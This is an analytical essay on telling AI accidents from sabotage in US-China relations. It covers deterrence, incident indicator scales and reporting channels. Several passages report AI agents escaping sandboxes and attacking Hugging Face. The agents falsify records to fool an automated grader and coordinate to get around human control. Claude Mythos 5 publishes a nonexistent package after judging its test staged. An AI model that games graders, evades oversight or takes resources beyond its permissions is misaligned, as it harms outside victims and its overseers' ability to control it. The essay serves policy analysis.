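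Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that the United States leads in AI. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but even a much smaller chance of sabotage would give investigators a reason to suspect it when a training run failed.

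### What suspicion does to the evidence

The earlier example concerned the claim that agents will resist reliable control. An overnight escape had a probability of 0.6 if the claim was true and 0.3 if it was false, so seeing one raised belief in the claim from 10% to about 18%.

Suppose a rival now runs a sabotage campaign that has a 50% chance of causing such an escape each year, whether or not agents resist control. The probability of at least one escape becomes

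$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.8$$

if the claim is true, and

$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.65$$

if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.2, and an escape now raises belief only from 10% to 12%. The agents may be just as hard to control as before, but their escapes are worse evidence of it.

The rival doesn't need to carry out the campaign if the observer believes it has. Delaney points out that China might plant hidden instructions in American models or merely claim to have done so, and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own AI in sensitive work. A false claim takes almost no effort to make, and the company would have great trouble disproving it.

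Suspicion of sabotage is also convenient for the people responsible for a failure. A laboratory whose AI agents had escaped would probably rather blame a foreign spy than its training methods when speaking to investors. Its government, having called the technology safe, might prefer that explanation too. Both could blame sabotage without lying if they searched harder for an intruder than for a flaw in the model and stopped once they found a suspicious login.

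In response to worries about identifying the attacker, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", since a country can fear sabotage without being able to prove who would do it. They are right about that, but the victim still has to recognise the sabotage as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild interference that signals discomfort and a readiness to go further. A victim that mistakes the interference for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, while an obvious attack sends the signal but invites retaliation. Stuxnet may well have slowed Iran down, but it could not have served as a warning to stop while the operators blamed faulty parts.

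### Can rivals see enough of each other?

MAIM also requires each side to know roughly what the other is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China can see enough of the other's work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm, which is harder to detect, may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model developed far more cheaply than those of its American rivals. Progress may also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying on them is provocative, because the information a country uses to monitor a rival's project could also help it copy the project.

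Arnold fears that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and attack, or that they might miss a real project. Because missing one could mean permanent defeat, each side has reason to strike on poor information before the other does. This applies the same 10% threshold to a rival's progress instead of a failure at home.

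Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but deny that it counts against MAIM in particular, because states racing for superintelligence would spy, misread each other and prepare attacks anyway. They think MAIM would reduce the danger through agreed escalation steps, continuing talks and data centre inspections. They also expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They think the lines that trigger a response can stay somewhat vague. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring American nuclear retaliation, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

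They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe, but inspections mainly show what a country is building. An inspector can confirm that a data centre holds 100,000 chips without learning why last month's training run on them failed, or whether an escaped agent had help.

Attackers may become even harder to identify. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a victim can see where a nuclear missile came from, but advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. They add that the attacker might be a swarm of agents with no clear operator. In July 2026, after the article appeared, a swarm attacked a company without anyone ordering it to.

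Security policy could make accidents and attacks easier or harder to tell apart. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies not to adopt the strongest protection, so that rivals can see into their projects and disrupt them without missiles. But the easier a laboratory is to enter, the more outsiders could have caused any failure there. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite, deterring conflict by making America's AI industry more resilient. In a well-protected laboratory, investigators could rule out most intruders and pay more attention to the model as a possible cause. However, rivals would also see less of the work inside and might fear it more.

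### An espionage report and a week of outages

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic treated the case as misuse, and the Chinese government denied involvement. Some security researchers said the report was exaggerated and gave outsiders too little information to verify its claims.

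These responses addressed different questions. Instructions from the hackers would show that people had directed the attack, but not that those people worked for China. Beijing's denial is hardly evidence, because China would have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible. The researchers mostly questioned how much of the work Claude had done, which only someone with the transcripts could judge. Anthropic had the transcripts and the account records, but its lobbying for chip limits gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to distrust what it said.

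A year later, a run of outages led people to suspect hackers or AI before anyone knew the causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes annoyance, jokes and conspiracy theories on social media. These were the main failures and the causes the operators gave.

| Date in November 2026 | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
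| 11 | Microsoft's email and other workplace services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer |
| 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded flights across the country for over four hours | A badly installed router (preliminary finding) |
| 16 | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
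| 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that "based on what we know today" the incidents were separate failures and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, as The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further, calling them completely unrelated and citing "zero evidence" of hostile involvement.

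AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of the outages. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. Clayton said some systems at the National Security Agency had not come back up after this work. So AI could contribute to an outage without any AI system misbehaving or anyone attacking. But the software fixes don't explain every outage that week, since the flights stopped after work to replace old copper wires with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas.

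The aviation case is also the best explained. In *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026), FAA head Bryan Bedford attributes it to a contractor who was trying to solve a network problem. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) adds that a fault in the main fibre line kept the new router from configuring itself properly, and that the network then flooded with data. Other engineers could check an account like that against the equipment, whereas a phrase such as "software bug" gives them much less to check. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything".

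An incomplete explanation is a reason to keep investigating, but it isn't evidence of an attack. If a router fault is just as probable with a saboteur as without one, it should not make anybody more suspicious, even though anyone can say after Stuxnet that sabotage would look exactly like a router fault. There are grounds for suspicion only when investigators find something that ordinary faults don't explain, such as unknown code or an unrecognised login.

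There was also a real attack in November. A person familiar with the matter told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that somebody had broken into an unclassified CIA system, though it was not clear who. Anyone who assumed that all of that month's trouble was accidental, or that all of it was hostile, would have misjudged at least one case.

### Who could settle the question

The table lists the evidence that would best separate the possible causes of an AI failure.

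| Evidence | What it helps to tell apart | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions people gave the agent | Misuse and misalignment | The developer, and whoever used the model |
| Records of who changed the code, training data or settings | Sabotage and an engineer's mistake | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Reruns of the model in a clean environment | A tendency in the model and interference with its surroundings | The developer, unless the model is open |
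| Unexplained code on the affected machines | Sabotage and an ordinary fault | The victim, and security companies that obtain a copy |
| A foreign government's orders | State sabotage and private crime | That government, and sometimes another country's spies |

A rerun is less conclusive here than it was in the dispute over shutdown. If a model breaks out again in a clean environment, the model itself probably has a tendency to do so, but a saboteur could have created that tendency by tampering with the training data. OpenAI's training probably encouraged its agents' habits by accident. To rule out sabotage, investigators would also need to know who wrote the training tasks and whether anyone altered them.

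At Natanz, nobody outside Iran had all the evidence. The IAEA's inspectors knew how many centrifuges were running, and Symantec had analysed Stuxnet's code. But Iran had never told the inspectors exactly which control equipment it used, so Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the code matched the plant. They drew on inspection reports, the code and interviews with officials, and still called their assessment preliminary. The inspectors had been publishing centrifuge counts every quarter for reasons unconnected with Stuxnet, and a private AI laboratory has no equivalent of them.

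Intelligence agencies may know whether an incident was an accident or an attack but be unable to show their evidence. If American spies had read Chinese messages proving that China had not caused an American laboratory's failure, publishing the messages would reveal how the spies got access to them. China could try to clear itself by opening the records of its own hacking units, but that would give the United States intelligence it wants.

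## Could rival states agree in advance on what would count as evidence?

Once an AI incident has a culprit, each government knows which definition would suit it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese cloud provider, American officials would be tempted to blame a faulty sandbox, and Chinese officials to call it a loss of control. If the agents were Chinese, the two would probably swap arguments. Before an incident, neither government knows which side it will be on, so each has less reason to insist on a definition that suits it. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there are no shared criteria for judging such events.

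Suppose that reporting an incident costs the culprit's government 6 units, in embarrassment and lost secrets, and that the warning is worth 10 to its rival. If both are equally likely to have the next incident, each can expect a duty to report to bring it

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 6 = 2$$

units, so both should sign. After the incident, the culprit sees only the cost of 6 and would refuse.

However, a government gains from this agreement only if its chance of being the culprit is below 62.5%. Most of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so an American official might put that chance at 80% and expect to lose 2.8 units. Warnings from China might be worth more than 10 units, because the United States has few other ways to learn of a failure inside a Chinese company, and the official would then have more reason to sign.

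### Seven signs and six levels

One set of criteria was available months before the July attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the signs of danger in advance, then watch for documented cases of them. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and their list has seven signs:

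- scheming
- deception, which means systematically giving people false beliefs
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as taking data or permissions that nobody granted
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to work in training
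- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while a model is in use.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The think tank's scale then grades the overall situation from 0 to 5. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research and testing.

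| Level | What puts the situation there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs observed anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more signs in the same system or context, or signs that are becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
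| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Broken control, failed corrections and harm on a large scale, or a system pursuing misaligned aims on its own with effects that spread through other systems |

An assessment rises from Level 1 to Level 2 when the behaviour appears outside the laboratory, and to Level 3 when cases start to form a pattern or signs appear together. Only Level 5 resembles loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. The lower levels describe what people have observed, and no level corresponds to a probability of catastrophe. Two governments could therefore agree that the world was at Level 3 and still disagree about how much danger it was in.

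### Why the summer came out at Level 2

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: the Hugging Face attack, the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models during hacking tests, and the misbehaviour of agents at the UK's AI Security Institute. The think tank's reasons were that the behaviour had affected real systems and that all three cases showed the same sign, unauthorised resource acquisition.

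In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a software package that did not exist and decided to publish one. To do this, it needed an account on a public software site. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour, and fifteen systems belonging to outsiders ran it. Claude had written in its reasoning that the plan was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", before deciding that the environment was staged.

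The think tank's findings seem to meet its criteria for a level above 2. It identified two signs in the Hugging Face case (resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation), and two signs in the same system are a criterion for Level 3. It identified three in the British case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three signs in a single case are listed under Level 4. It did not explain why its assessment was still Level 2. Perhaps it gave more weight to the fact that all the cases began in tests, or that the British institute had found no resulting harm.

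Two honest assessors could disagree in the same way about the Hugging Face attack alone, even if both knew the facts that came out later in August. One might choose Level 2, reasoning that the attack was an isolated incident, however many agents took part, because it came from one test at one company, which had switched off its safety filters. This assessor might also see resource acquisition as the only obvious sign. The agents did falsify records, but they did it to fool an automated grader, and the think tank defines deception as giving false beliefs to humans.

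The second assessor might point out that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, so the attack looks like goal misgeneralisation. The agents also coordinated to get around human control, which fits the definition of manipulation and brings the number of signs to three. The damage to Hugging Face's infrastructure is measurable harm. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had found the same weakness in the sandbox and given up, so the behaviour was becoming more sophisticated. This assessor would choose at least Level 3.

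Whether the second assessor goes on to Level 4 depends partly on how they read the scale, which lists four conditions separated by semicolons: widespread incidents, three signs, concealment and harm. The July attack qualifies if any one condition is enough, but not if a case must meet all four, because one attack is not widespread.

A better-drafted scale could settle some of this by specifying whether a test that reaches a real company counts as production, whether 700 agents in one attack count as one incident, and which conditions must occur together. It would not settle whether the behaviour was goal misgeneralisation, because that depends on how OpenAI trained its models, and only OpenAI has the full training records.

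### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents but have not publicly agreed on what counts as one. Their earlier talks failed because the two sides had not agreed on what to discuss. At their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

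In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try again. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", which is a plan against misuse. Also in May, AI Safety in China reported a broader proposal from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University for the two countries to exchange information about safety incidents and methods of testing models.

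Bessent proposed the incident channel at talks in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US trade representative said that chip export controls were not up for discussion. Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal, but the two sides had a deal by the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week.

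*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and a further exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version referred to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses the same terms as the Chinese version. The difference in vocabulary is probably harmless. The more important change is that neither announcement repeated Bessent's threshold of a national security event or set another.

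That threshold would have left a lot of room for disagreement. An American official could reasonably have decided that the July attack did not meet it, since one private American company had broken into another. If the victim had been a Chinese cloud company, Beijing would almost certainly have decided that the attack met it.

Chinese commentary has been more specific about what the channel needs. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-affiliated account, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The account argued that nobody can collect cases without reports, or learn how the risks develop without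 cases. These are the right questions, but the post did not answer them.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the United States and China planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

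When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither side had explained how the meeting's main known result on AI, the understanding about military decisions, would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

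It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue met. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month, in a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"). By early December, neither government appears to have announced a session, a reporting threshold, or a duty to report, though they may have agreed on some of this privately. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to meet again.

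Even a vaguely defined channel for reporting incidents has some value. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. Officials who have exchanged routine reports about minor AI escapes would at least know whom to call about a serious one, and might be slower to assume sabotage.

### What companies already have to report

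A government can share information only about the AI incidents it knows of, and it usually learns of them from companies. Two existing sets of rules differ greatly in how they define what a company must report.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

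- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

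The July attack didn't kill or injure anyone, so only the last kind might apply. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to deceive an imaginary grader, not the company. The state could answer that a grader is one of the developer's controls. A law written for such dangers might therefore not require a report of the year's largest known AI break-in.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. The July attack counts as a cybersecurity breach on its face, whatever its cause. This makes the European approach a better model for rivals, because Chinese and American officials could agree that agents had entered a company's servers without permission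 while still disagreeing about why.

California's rules might matter to Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying that federal cooperation may be slow but California could go first in building trust and rules. But California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records. Its annual summaries begin in 2027 and are anonymised, so Chinese officials would learn little from them about any particular event.

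### Would the criteria survive a real incident?

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. A full report of an escape could reveal what an unreleased model can do and which flaws it used, and a rival could exploit both. A first report could leave most of that out and still serve as a warning if it gave the time of the incident, the networks affected and whether the agents had stopped. The reporting state could disclose the cause months later or keep it secret. Such reports would be useful in an emergency but much less useful as evidence about loss of control.

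Companies might also not know what their agents have done. Until OpenAI recognised its own agents in July, Washington could not have told Beijing whose they were. Shortening the deadlines would not fix this, because they start only when a company finds out. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the summer's cases. A duty to monitor risky tests would probably help the channel more than a shorter deadline.

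Pressure can also change how people apply agreed thresholds, as the think tank's own use of its scale suggests. As an easy precaution, American and Chinese officials could grade the same ten past incidents separately and then compare results. If one side put the Hugging Face attack at Level 2 and the other at Level 4, they would discover the ambiguity before any decision depended on it. They would also have to avoid punishing honesty, because a country that searches its companies' records finds more incidents and gets a worse grade than one that doesn't search, which stays near Level 0.

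States may not report an incident even when a treaty requires it. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident if radioactive material might cross a border and affect safety abroad. Russia is a party to it, but reported no accident when ruthenium spread across Europe in 2017. Other countries could measure the ruthenium, but a rival state would have nothing to measure if an AI company's agents never left its network.

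The independent root-cause investigations that METR has called for would help with the records that companies hold. Their terms should also be settled before an incident. If governments agreed now on a standard list of questions, including what instructions the agents had and how training had shaped their behaviour, a company could not later leave out the ones it would rather not answer. The Institute for Security and Technology found that this summer's disclosures varied widely in detail and that the British institute's was the most thorough, so that disclosure may be a usable template.

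It is harder to see who could investigate for both countries. Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts run an unreleased American model, and Beijing would be just as reluctant to let American experts run a Chinese one. Each side could use its own investigators and publish the results, but the other would have to believe them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as obstacles to the alert channel, and Beijing already wants to separate genuine safety threats from commercial rivalry.

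Rival states could check some facts without trusting each other, however. Two matching credentials were enough to show OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were investigating the same event. A Chinese victim and an American developer could also compare stolen credentials through the channel, each checking the other's list against its own logs. A match would be very hard to explain as coincidence. This would work only for attacks that left traces in both countries, but those are also the attacks most likely to start a crisis.
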